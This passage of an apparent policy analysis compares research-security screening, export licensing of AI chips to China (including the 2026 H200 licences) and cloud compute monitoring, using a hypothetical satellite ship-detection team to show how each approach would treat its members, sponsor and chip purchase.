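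| EU Council recommendation of 2024 | Universities and funders in member states | No list; institutions assess each partner | Yes, as part of a general risk assessment |

The schemes differ most in how they treat past affiliations. Under Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and the Biden administration kept, a Chinese engineer's degree from a university that supports military-civil fusion counts against her permanently, even if she left at 22 and has worked on medical scanners ever since. In Canada, a researcher can resolve the problem by giving up a disqualifying post before applying. The Pentagon's five-year lookback falls between the two.

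The Canadian rule makes sense if the worry is that an employer can give orders, since a former employer usually can't. The American visa rule makes more sense if the worry is about loyalty or a possible return to the same institution, but a degree is weak evidence of either. Because the State Department has not published its list of institutions, applicants can't easily tell whether their university is the reason for a refusal. The department said in September 2020 that it had revoked more than 1,000 visas under the proclamation.

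Canada's list had 103 organisations when the government published it in January 2024: 85 in China, 12 in Iran and six in Russia. The funding rule took effect that May. It applies only when a project aims to advance one of the listed technologies, so a historian with an honorary post at a listed organisation in Harbin can still get a federal grant. Using an established AI tool for other research does not count as advancing AI.

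ATAS depends more on the research itself. Applicants must describe their proposed research to obtain a certificate from the British Foreign Office before they apply for a visa. Computer science and AI are among the subjects that require a certificate at research level. A student who changes topic may need a new one, so officials are assessing the project as well as the applicant's career. The EU's recommendation, which the Council adopted in May 2024, relies least on lists. It is not binding and singles out no country. The Council advises institutions to consider the sensitivity of the research, the partner's links to armed forces and the conditions in the partner's country, which takes far more expertise than looking up a name.

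### Getting onto a public supercomputer

Public AI computing centres mostly deal with foreign users before they look at anyone's career, by asking where the applicant's institution is.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF has led as a pilot since January 2024, serves researchers and educators based in the United States. Basic eligibility depends on the researcher's institution, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university can in principle join a project, but an American professor at a Chinese university cannot lead one. Individual centres may add their own checks. The Department of Energy's laboratories, for instance, vet foreign nationals before giving them accounts.

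EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, similarly gives computing time to users established in an EU member state or in a country associated with the relevant EU programmes. The EU regulation behind it directs the machines towards civilian applications, and applicants for large allocations must submit a project for review. The UK's AI Research Resource, whose largest machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, is also mainly for researchers and companies based in Britain.

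A foreign team will therefore usually need a local partner, who applies for the time and answers for how the team uses it. In practice, much of the screening then falls to the partner's university. The size of the request also affects how closely reviewers look. Isambard-AI has 5,448 processors of roughly the H100's class, so the ship-detection team's 1,000 would take up 18 per cent of the machine for three months. Reviewers would examine a request like that carefully, but would pay much less attention to a visiting postdoc who logged in under the host group's existing allocation.

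### The 2026 audits

On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities to audit their foreign collaborations, end the problematic ones and report by the end of the month. It was interested in ties to organisations on the Section 1286 list and to successors to the Confucius Institutes, the Chinese government's language and culture centres. DefenseScoop obtained the names of the universities, which include MIT, Harvard and Berkeley, but not the reasons for choosing them (*Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries*, 2026).

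Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities’ partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026), she said her council had helped create the first version of the list and that most of the council's members had since moved away from partnerships with listed institutions. She also feared that the Pentagon would blame universities for partnerships older than the list.

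The Pentagon announced the results on 19 October, in a release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer (2026) reprinted. The audits led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", or just under three per university. Some ended relationships with listed bodies, while others were precautionary and involved unlisted bodies. The release did not include a figure for either group.

These numbers are evidence that universities respond when their funding is at risk, but they aren't much evidence of intent. A university loses little by ending a harmless exchange and could lose its Pentagon grants by keeping a defensible one, so universities would have cut ties under this pressure whether or not the ties were dangerous. People whom GAO interviewed said that, in individual cases, institutions may care more about their relationship with the funder than about defending their staff. The Pentagon's release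 does not mention any case of a terminated relationship having helped a foreign military. Such cases may exist, and officials may have good reasons to keep them secret, but the number of terminations is not evidence of them.

### Missing documents and short visits

A year earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department was barely checking the forms it collected. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) was originally classified, but Defense News obtained it through a records request. According to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026), two staff members were responsible for overseeing more than 27,000 academic awards. If they had split the work and reviewed every award once a year, they would have had about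 eight minutes for each.

About 80 per cent of the Air Force funding transactions in the inspector general's sample lacked documents that could reveal problematic relationships. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had also failed to make required annual checks for banned talent programmes. These failings by reviewers do not show that any researcher was hiding a military purpose, but they mean that the Pentagon should not be much reassured by a low number of detected cases.

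Gaps in researchers' disclosure forms are usually not deliberate. In Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, Michael Shannon, a former government investigator who now works for the risk-assessment company IPTalons, estimates from company data that roughly 95 per cent of US-funded researchers have international connections and that 75 to 80 per cent of that group have failed to report something. He considers about 3 to 5 per cent of the omissions deliberate.

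By his estimates, 950 of every 1,000 researchers would have foreign connections, 710 to 760 would have something missing from their forms, and perhaps 20 to 40 would have left it out on purpose. A reviewer who treated every omission as concealment would be wrong at least 19 times out of 20, and even a deliberate omission may only hide a second salary. The figures deserve some caution because they come from a company that sells risk assessments.

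A larger dataset comes from a study by Xueying Han, published in October 2026 by Digital Science, a research technology company. The study covered more than 3 million papers that acknowledged US federal support between 2016 and 2025, representing about 1.9 million researchers with US affiliations. Han checked the papers' affiliations against restricted-entity lists kept by the United States and its allies. Among researchers linked to both a restricted body and a US institution, 48.2 per cent had held the US affiliation for 24 months or less.

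The study reports 14,549 of these short-term researchers. If they are the 48.2 per cent of the group, the whole group has about 30,000 people, or 1.6 per cent of the 1.9 million. This fits Han's finding that only 2 per cent of researchers had a US and a restricted affiliation in the same year. The share of federally supported papers with a restricted affiliation fell by 30 per cent between 2018 and 2025.

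Han's main concern is that disclosure rules can miss visitors. During an American appointment, a researcher's official affiliation is usually the host university, so a disclosure form may not show where they worked before. This weakness matters for computing centres that rely on the host to know its own people. But a short stay is a poor sign of bad intent, because visiting scholars from all countries make them. Estimates of a stay's length from publication data can also be wrong. A scholar who spent four years in the United States but published there in only one of them might look like a brief visitor.

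Digital Science (2026) has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that screens researchers for restricted ties. Even so, Han proposes screening all researchers consistently and applying cooling-off periods where the research is sensitive enough to warrant them, rather than imposing broad restrictions.

### Automated vetting

With so few reviewers, the Pentagon is turning to software. In January 2026 it told its Chief Digital and AI Office to identify tools for automated vetting and continuous monitoring, and to create a common database of research grants.

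Such tools typically collect names from disclosure forms, papers, patents and web pages. They work out which records refer to the same person or institution, then look for matches on the lists. Mistakes can happen at each stage. Different Chinese names often look identical in Latin letters. Institutions also go by several names. For example, the Section 1286 list gives eight alternative names for one electronic measurement laboratory at North University of China. Journals take time to publish, so the affiliation on a paper may be out of date by the time the paper appears.

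Software can identify names more easily than the relationships between them. In September 2025 the Republican-led House Select Committee on China published a report, prepared partly with AI tools, that accused the Pentagon of subsidising 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. C4ISRNET describes two errors in it. The report named the Wuhan National Laboratory for Optoelectronics as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors and no federal funding. The report also treated a paper on single-electron transistors, by an author with Chinese military ties, as a Pentagon-funded project, when the paper only referred to earlier work that the US military had funded.

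In both cases, the institutions existed and had some connection, but the report described the connection incorrectly. Two mistakes among 1,400 papers do not establish an error rate, and human researchers make the same kind of mistake. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities says some of the AI errors repeat those investigators made under the China Initiative, the Justice Department's earlier programme of prosecutions. He warns that tools built on citation data can misidentify a shared byline as direct contact, or an old tie as a current one.

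Former intelligence officials are more positive about the software, but they don't want it to decide cases. David Cattler, who ran the agency that vets people for US security clearances, thinks it can help analysts find the important cases among many duplicate alerts. Jeffrey Stoff, a Chinese linguist who worked in the intelligence community for 18 years, would use it for laborious jobs such as checking names on disclosure forms against blacklists. He argues that people still need to check the output, since some harmful ties never appear in a form a machine can read.

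Outsiders cannot easily test how well the Pentagon's tools work, because the department does not disclose its criteria or how it weights them. The risk of error is also uneven, since 570 of 657 NIH allegations of improper foreign influence up to November 2024 involved China. Federal law forbids research security reviews that discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin, but GAO found that none of the five agencies had assessed whether its safeguards against discrimination were adequate.

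### How much a tie can tell

Defenders of affiliation screening can concede many of these problems. Their best argument is the same as the one for checking ownership, which is that a post or a grant, unlike a purpose, is usually on record somewhere. Requiring disclosure also gives people a reason to avoid ties they would rather not explain. People who lie can be prosecuted, and a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber over false statements about a Chinese talent programme. Institutions can be liable too. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon* (2026) reports that Ohio State University agreed in August 2026 to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had failed to disclose employees' Chinese affiliations.

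Restricted affiliations have fallen since 2018, which is consistent with disclosure deterring people. But the pandemic and tighter visa rules also reduced exchanges during those years, so the fall doesn't show how much disclosure contributed.

Some defenders think the lists are too short. The Washington Times (2025) reports that House investigators complained that the Pentagon had identified only a small number of China's talent programmes and defence laboratories. Lists can also become outdated. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) notes that BIS had made no additions to the Entity List since October 2025, and argues that a list that stops growing loses value because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries.

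Critics reply that a listed employer is a poor guide to what a person is working on. The Pentagon's funding ban covers every employee of a listed university, including those who study coral or medieval poetry. Longer lists would catch more military researchers, but each general university added would also catch thousands of people who have nothing to do with weapons. Someone with no tie to a listed institution can also do military work, and even an honest disclosure form would not reveal it.

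The critics are right that most co-authorships and old degrees are weak evidence of intent. But a current paid post at a naval academy is much stronger evidence, because the employer has a military purpose and can tell the researcher what to do. Concealing the post makes the evidence stronger still. Weaker ties are a good reason to read the project description, but two people with 27,000 awards to cover do not have time to do that.

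### The ship team's people

Suppose the ship-detection team works at a Brazilian university and wants to get computing through an American partner with a Pentagon grant. Its leader, a Brazilian, was a postdoc until 2023 at the Aerospace Information Research Institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The second member recently wrote a paper with someone at Ocean University of China. The third is a Chinese doctoral student whose first degree is from Beihang University. All three Chinese institutions are on the Section 1286 list.

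If the American university names all three as key people, the leader's old post and the colleague's paper both require conditions. The student's degree does not, because the Pentagon's definition of affiliation excludes students. But a consular officer applying Proclamation 10043 would consider the same degree and could refuse her a visa to visit the American partner. If the co-author from Ocean University joined the project, the Pentagon would need a waiver to fund it.

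The leader's former post would not matter for a Canadian federal grant. If the leader had kept an honorary title at an organisation on Canada's list, eligibility would depend on whether the research advanced a sensitive technology. Developing a new method for finding small ships from space probably would, whereas running an existing detector on port images might not. The leader would need an ATAS certificate to do the work in Britain, and officials would read a description of the project before deciding whether to issue one.

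The sponsor could change the result again. A Chinese shipping company would raise a concern under the funding heading of the Pentagon's matrix, even if it were privately owned and wanted only a better berth timetable, because the matrix counts any organisation subject to the Chinese government's jurisdiction as a foreign entity of concern. A Brazilian company that builds targeting systems for its own navy would normally raise no concern, as with the headquarters test.

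## Judging each declared use and attaching conditions

A Brazilian company that builds targeting systems for the country's navy passes the ownership and affiliation tests, while a Chinese port authority fails them. Advocates of judging each declared use think this shows that the tests sort requests by the wrong criteria. They want officials to read the ship team's proposal and ask what the port and the rescue service will do with the model.

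The case for licensing assumes that most foreign customers for computing are banks, shops, hospitals and universities, so banning sales to a whole country would mostly block harmless work. Under licensing, officials can approve that work and spend their time on the few hard requests, which they can grant with conditions such as fewer chips or a ban on resale. An approved customer also has a reason to comply, because it will want more chips next year, whereas a customer that BIS has refused has less reason to avoid smugglers. The weakness of licensing is that a declared use is only a promise, and someone must be able to check whether the customer kept it.

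### From application to inspection

The chip seller, as the exporter, applies for the licence, so the ship team would probably never deal with BIS directly. The seller would describe the chips, their number and value, everyone involved in the sale, and the intended use. It would usually attach an end-use statement, in which the buyer says what it will do with the goods and promises not to resell them or send them elsewhere without permission. For computers that need a licence for China, BIS wants a statement issued by China's Ministry of Commerce. The US government can then complain to the ministry if the buyer breaks its promise, but this offers little reassurance to anyone worried mainly about the Chinese state.

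The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, as GAO notes. Each department can recommend approval, refusal or conditions. If they disagree, a committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides, and a department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average. The law sets a benchmark of 90 days.

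Before deciding, BIS can order a pre-licence check, in which an official confirms that the buyer exists and is a plausible user of the goods. After delivery, it can order a post-shipment verification, in which an official visits the buyer to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as declared. BIS completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, but only 54 took place before a licence decision. That is about one for every 560 applications, so officials decide almost every case on paper.

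BIS gives each visit one of three ratings. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavourable" means the official found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the official could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or had moved. Under a policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a visit from happening within 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes further purchases harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the buyer to the Entity List.

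### Whom the law treats as military

Officials who judge exports by their use need a definition of military use. The main American definition is in section 744.21 of the EAR, which requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that certain goods are for a "military end use" or a "military end user" in China, Russia or a few other countries. The rule covers everything under the EAR for Russia, but for China it covers a list of less sensitive goods, many of which could otherwise be exported without a licence. Advanced AI chips need a licence for China anyway, but the definitions still matter because BIS uses them in its licence terms.

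Military end use means building an item into a weapon or other military equipment, or using it to help develop, produce, operate or maintain such equipment. Military end users include the armed services, coast guards, the national police, intelligence organisations, and anyone whose work is meant to support a military end use. China's coast guard has belonged to the People's Armed Police since 2018, while its Ministry of Transport runs a civilian rescue service. Of the two, only the rescue service would count as a civilian recipient of the ship team's detector.

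Suppliers have more trouble identifying companies that support military uses. A remote-sensing firm might have one naval contract and fifty civilian ones. BIS's list of military end users is not exhaustive, so a supplier cannot assume that an unlisted firm is civilian.

The catch-all clause in Article 4 of the EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation is narrower than the American rule. For military uses, it applies to unlisted goods only if the destination or the purchasing country is under an arms embargo. It covers building goods into military equipment and using them to develop, make or maintain such equipment, but has no separate category for military users. An ordinary server for a navy's payroll office could therefore need a licence under the American rule but not under the European clause. An exporter that knows of a military use must tell its national authority, which then decides whether the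 sale needs authorisation. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration from 1989, and whether that is enough for Article 4 is open to argument.

China asks foreign buyers for similar promises. Under its dual-use regulations, in force since December 2024, exporters submit documents on the end user and end use, and the end user must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without permission. The Ministry of Commerce can add a buyer to a watch list for not cooperating with checks, and it can bar exports to a buyer that breaks its promises. Two days after the regulations took effect, the ministry banned dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes. An American laboratory that buys Chinese materials may therefore have to prove that it is civilian, much as Chinese laboratories do when they buy American chips.

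### Supercomputers in India, Russia and China

Governments faced the same problem with supercomputers in the 1980s and 1990s. Weather services needed the machines for forecasts and weapons laboratories needed them to simulate nuclear explosions, and both tasks involve calculating how fluids move.

India wanted a supercomputer from the American manufacturer Cray to forecast the monsoon. Officials in Washington worried that Indian scientists would also use it for nuclear weapons or code-breaking. In 1987 the United States agreed to sell India an X-MP/14, a less powerful model than it had asked for. The sale came with safeguards that limited the machine to weather and related civilian research and restricted who could use it, and Cray staff were on site. American export rules later listed safeguards that officials could attach to supercomputer licences, including individual passwords, daily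 inspection of usage logs and limits on remote terminals.

This supervision was much closer than an occasional visit. It was practical because India was buying one very expensive machine for one building, with a fairly small group of users. The weaker model also limited what India could do, however well the supervision worked.

In 1995 the Clinton administration announced looser computer export rules for countries such as Russia, China and India. Exporters could sell many mid-range computers to civilian customers there without a licence but still needed one for military customers, so they had to judge for themselves which kind of customer they had.

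Some American computer sellers misjudged how their machines would be used. In early 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American computers. Silicon Graphics had sold four to Chelyabinsk-70 and said it had understood they were for environmental work. IBM machines had reached another weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, through a middleman. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million, and Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003. Also in 1997, American officials discovered that a Sun Microsystems computer sold through a Hong Kong dealer was at a military institute in Changsha, China, and the Chinese government sent it back.

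Both laboratories in the sales to Russia were well known for designing nuclear weapons, so a basic check of the customer should have been enough. Those sales do not show that civilian and military uses are impossible to tell apart. The Changsha case is more worrying for anyone who relies on declared use, because the computer had gone through a dealer, and even an honest statement from the dealer would have been little help in determining where it ended up.

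Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the government before sending computers above a certain speed to these countries, and the Commerce Department had to visit every such machine after delivery.

In a 1998 review of the computer controls, GAO found that the visits normally established only that a computer was where it was supposed to be. Officials from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide what a computer was doing and that the inspectors had no special training in computers. Experts could have learned more from the data inside the machine, but this would have been expensive and intrusive.

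Checks on other dual-use goods had similar problems. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) covers fiscal years 2000 to 2002, when the Commerce Department approved 26,340 licences. Nearly 7,700 were for countries of concern, according to the Arms Control Association, and officials carried out 428 post-shipment checks in those countries. The inspectors often did not know which conditions they were supposed to check. FreightWaves reports that they also lacked the technical training to judge compliance, that China limited their access to sites, and that the results had little effect on later licences.

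A second FreightWaves article reports that 325 of the visits, about three quarters, had favourable results. The other 103 did not necessarily uncover diversions, since a visit can also fail because nobody lets the inspector in. The visits' limited effect on later licences was arguably a bigger problem for case-by-case decisions than their small number, because officials judging a new request need to know how the customer behaved last time.

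### Checks in China today

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. BIS approved 642 verifications in that period, and American companies sent about 9.3 million exports there, or roughly 14,600 exports per verification. The ratio understates the coverage, because most exports need no licence and BIS tries to pick the riskier ones. But the absolute numbers were also small, given that they covered every kind of controlled good sent to the world's second-largest economy. BIS approved 62 verifications in 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024.

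Inspectors never carried out 23 of the 642 end-use checks, and staff left another 76 open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 of these cases, staff had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the internal watch list, so later applications from the same parties could have escaped extra scrutiny. BIS managers did not know about the backlog until the auditors told them, partly because the case-tracking system cannot send reminders. Seven weeks earlier, the auditors' office had also found, in an audit of the Russia and Belarus controls, that BIS had no detailed procedures for end-use checks.

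BIS accepted the recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that visits are only one part of that enforcement. This is a fair point about smuggling, since investigators can also work from shipping records and informants. It is less convincing for licence conditions, because the inspector general calls end-use checks BIS's main way of verifying that buyers use goods as intended.

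A congresswoman told a hearing in February 2026 that BIS had only 11 export control officers abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*. Such officers made about 88 per cent of the visits in fiscal year 2025, which works out at nearly 150 each, or about three a week. David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told the same hearing that he had not yet seen evidence of China blocking checks for long periods. If that is right, access has improved since GAO's 2004 report. But Peters also described his resources as "spread thin", according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*.

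Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) reports that the administration has asked Congress for $301 million for enforcement in fiscal year 2027, up from $122 million, and for 370 more posts. More officers could visit more buyers and close cases on time, but they would still mostly count machines unless BIS also hired people who could examine what the machines had been running.

### The H200 licences

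In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the case-by-case approach to exports of some AI chips to China, which it had previously presumed it would refuse. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The best-known of these is Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing power as the H100 but more memory.

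To qualify for case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. It must also certify that the total computing power of a product shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the supplier has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

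Other terms concern the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military end use or end user and that no such user will have remote access to them. It must also give BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and physical security, and a list of any intended remote customers that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, China, Russia or six other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, the buyer and its tenants need permission from BIS to pass the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users, and they may not give military users remote access to those models.

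Officials can check the terms about supply, volume and performance without leaving the United States, but the terms meant to keep the chips away from the Chinese armed forces depend largely on information from the buyer. The cap is the exception, since it limits how much computing the armed forces could obtain even if every buyer lied. But BIS tied the cap to American sales, so it rises whenever Nvidia sells more at home, whether or not the risk from China has changed.

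The Institute for Security and Technology argues that verifying end use inside China is "structurally very difficult" because buyers can move chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and military-civil fusion makes commercial work hard to separate from military work. It cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese organisations buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

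Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the policy in an agency press release, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips and software will be slower to build a rival industry. This does not answer the objection about verification, and the Institute for Security and Technology doubts the commercial argument too. Chinese officials have reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones, so China may use the H200 only to fill a gap until its own factories catch up.

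A better defence of the conditions is that they make an American company certify facts to its own government, and BIS can punish that company without Beijing's help. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for sending chip-making equipment to a firm on the Entity List. The threat of such a fine gives Nvidia a good reason to question its customers and avoid obscure ones. It is much less effective when a large, respectable customer quietly does some work for the armed forces, because Nvidia would probably never find out.

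So far, China has limited the trade more than the American conditions have. Nvidia received a licence for small quantities in February, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that they had held back after guidance from Beijing. Chinese officials were also said to worry that routing the chips through American territory, which Washington treats as a safeguard, could introduce hidden vulnerabilities.

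In July Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had shipped, according to UDN's *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*. He had given the committee the details in confidence. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for chips going to Chinese companies in third countries, so the two companies have few places to put them. Hong Kong is one, because the EAR treats it as part of China rather than as a third country.

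About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by November, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason.

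The numbers are hard to reconcile. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion may include other chips. Even if all of it were for H200s, it would pay for only about 80,000 at $30,000 each, which leaves most of the reported stock unexplained. Nvidia may not yet have counted the chips as sold, or the sources may be wrong about the total.

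The Institute for Security and Technology is right that BIS has no reliable way to check most of the terms on use. Relatively few chips have reached the mainland, and they arrived only recently, so an absence of reported violations would be weak evidence that buyers will keep to the terms. Outsiders may not learn much later either. An August 2025 law requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). The part on licences would not cover ByteDance and Tencent's purchases unless a listed company was involved.

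### Conditions for the ship team

Suppose the ship-detection team works at a Chinese university and wants to buy its 1,000 H100s for a machine room on campus. Its partner is the Ministry of Transport's civilian rescue service. The H100 is below both performance limits, so the seller could apply for case-by-case review. If officials found the declared use plausible, they could consider several conditions.

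| Condition | What it would guard against | Whether anyone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer chips | Spare capacity for other work | Yes, the seller controls how many it delivers |
| No resale or removal of the chips | Diversion of the hardware | Yes, by comparing serial numbers, if an inspector visits |
| Access for named researchers only | Use by outsiders | Partly, since logs record accounts but not who gave the researcher the task |
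| One label, "vessel", in the training data | A detector that recognises types of warship | Only if an expert examines the data, and the team could add labels later |
| No transfer of the weights without permission | Diversion of the finished model | Hardly, because a copy can leave the building on a small drive |

Reducing the number of chips is the most useful condition. Officials could approve a few dozen, enough for an ordinary ship detector, and ask the team to justify the rest. If the team wants the rest for a general model of satellite imagery, its explanation would help officials judge what else that model could do. Officials could also suggest renting chips abroad, where the operator can cut off access after three months.

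The condition on weights would address the most likely route to the navy, but the January terms might not impose it here. They restrict transfers of weights only where the buyer rents out its chips, and this university wants to use all of its chips itself. BIS could write the restriction into the licence separately. It would then have grounds to punish the university if a copy of the weights turned up at a defence contractor, but an inspector in the machine room could not tell that it had been taken.

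The licence would also do little to prevent much of what could happen later. A navy would need to train the model further on warships, but this might take only a few days on a single server, which a Chinese defence contractor could easily provide for itself. Officials would have to trust the university about the model, although they could be fairly confident about where the chips were.

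## Judging by observed activity: monitoring of compute

Officials could watch the university much more closely if it rented the chips, because the operator can measure the chips' activity and cut off access. People who favour judging by observed activity think officials then no longer have to settle everything at the start, because the operator can go on judging for as long as the work lasts. If the ship team took a naval contract in September, the operator could find out before an inspector visited, provided that the naval work looked different from the port work.

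Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, made this argument about Chinese customers of American cloud companies. They added that a buyer can combine many small chip purchases into one large cluster without the exporter seeing it. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers and preferred to monitor the largest ones. They expected a ban to cost US companies business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere.

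### What an operator can measure

How much monitoring achieves depends on what the operator can see. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Governing Through the Cloud*, using providers' published privacy policies and interviews with providers.

The least intrusive information is what every operator needs to run an account: a name, a billing address, payment details and IP addresses. It helps establish who the customer is, though a determined customer can falsify much of it, and it contains no information about the computation.

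Billing records also show the type and number of chips and the hours of use. Customers have little ability to alter these figures, which set an upper limit on the computing done. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, the ship team's 1,000 chips could do at most about 7.7 × 10^24 operations in 90 days.

Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting, and it works even if the operator does not know what the program does. The size of the order also roughly indicates the type of work. Ten chips are too few to train a very large model, but a customer who rents tens of thousands of linked chips is probably training one.

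Readings from the chips, such as how busy the processors are and how much memory a job uses, are more informative. The operator can use them to replace the upper limit with an estimate. They also help it distinguish AI from other computing, and training from serving (running a finished model for its users). In each training step, the model processes a batch of data, then the program works backwards to calculate how each weight should change and updates the weights. Serving involves only processing the data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) puts the backward calculation at twice the work of processing the data, so training takes about three times as much energy as serving for the same amount of data.

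Network traffic also helps distinguish training a model from serving one. Chips that train a model together exchange updates in regular patterns and send little data outside the group, whereas chips that serve a model receive requests and return answers all day. Traffic between machines also indicates how many of them are working on one job. If a customer sends results straight to another organisation, the address may identify the recipient. This is the closest any routine signal comes to revealing the purpose of the work, but the results often go only to the customer's own office.

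A building's power draw gives only a coarse indication of the computing inside it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, but that electricity use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. Measuring a single chip thousands of times a second reveals far more detail and is therefore more intrusive. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's design and weights from physical traces.

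The most intrusive step is to read the customer's code and data, including the labels on the training images. Providers do not normally do this, and Heim and colleagues concluded that providers could not yet verify such details any other way. A provider therefore has good evidence of how much computing a customer uses and fair evidence of what type it is, but almost no evidence of what the model is for.

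### Customer checks and the provider's role

Egan and Heim took the idea of a KYC scheme for computing from banking. The US government would set a threshold in total operations, which operators can work out from the chip-hours they already bill. For customers above the threshold, operators would verify identities, keep records, look for signs of fraud, and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. They would not have to read anyone's data. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold as training became more efficient. Egan and Heim also suggested that export rules restrict Entity List companies' access to above-threshold computing.

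Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role, in which providers would secure the models they host, keep records of use, verify what customers say, and cut off customers who break the rules. To verify a claim, a provider first identifies which of its machines could run the jobs that regulators care about and collects readings from known jobs on those machines. A customer who wants to use them proves its identity and declares what it will run. Software then compares readings from the actual job with the declaration, and staff follow up if the two disagree or the result is unclear. This could catch a customer that said it was training a ship detector but was running a chatbot for paying users, though it would probably miss one that trained a different ship detector from the one it declared.

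In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. An executive order of October 2023 had also called for reports on foreign customers who trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The remote access rule of November 2026 requires chip sellers to ask how a foreign data centre checks its customers, but those checks concern ownership rather than activity.

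Ansari's April 2026 study rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. It rates billing records as ready to use because providers already keep them, and customer checks as "near-term". A provider can carry out these checks alone, but providers do not pool their records, so none knows what a customer has rented elsewhere. The study also rates workload classification as ready to use where customers cooperate, but that rating needs a closer look.

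### Experiments on telling workloads apart

In support of that rating, Ansari cites 95 per cent accuracy in identifying AI training. The figure comes from an experiment that tested whether software could tell which neural network was being trained, not whether it could tell training from other computing. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, published data from 3,430 neural network training runs on a supercomputer with Nvidia V100 chips, with seven readings for each chip, including memory use, temperature and power. The task was to identify which of 26 networks each run was training. Their best method was right 93 per cent of the time when it used a minute from the middle of each run. The first minute was harder, possibly because different jobs look alike while they load data. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of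 Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, then got above 95 per cent by summarising each run from start to finish.

The test included no weather models, no physics simulations and no finished models serving users. The 95 per cent figure therefore does not measure how well software can separate AI training from other work. Heim and colleagues point out that researchers generated most of the labelled data by running the jobs themselves, which probably made those jobs more uniform than the jobs of paying customers.

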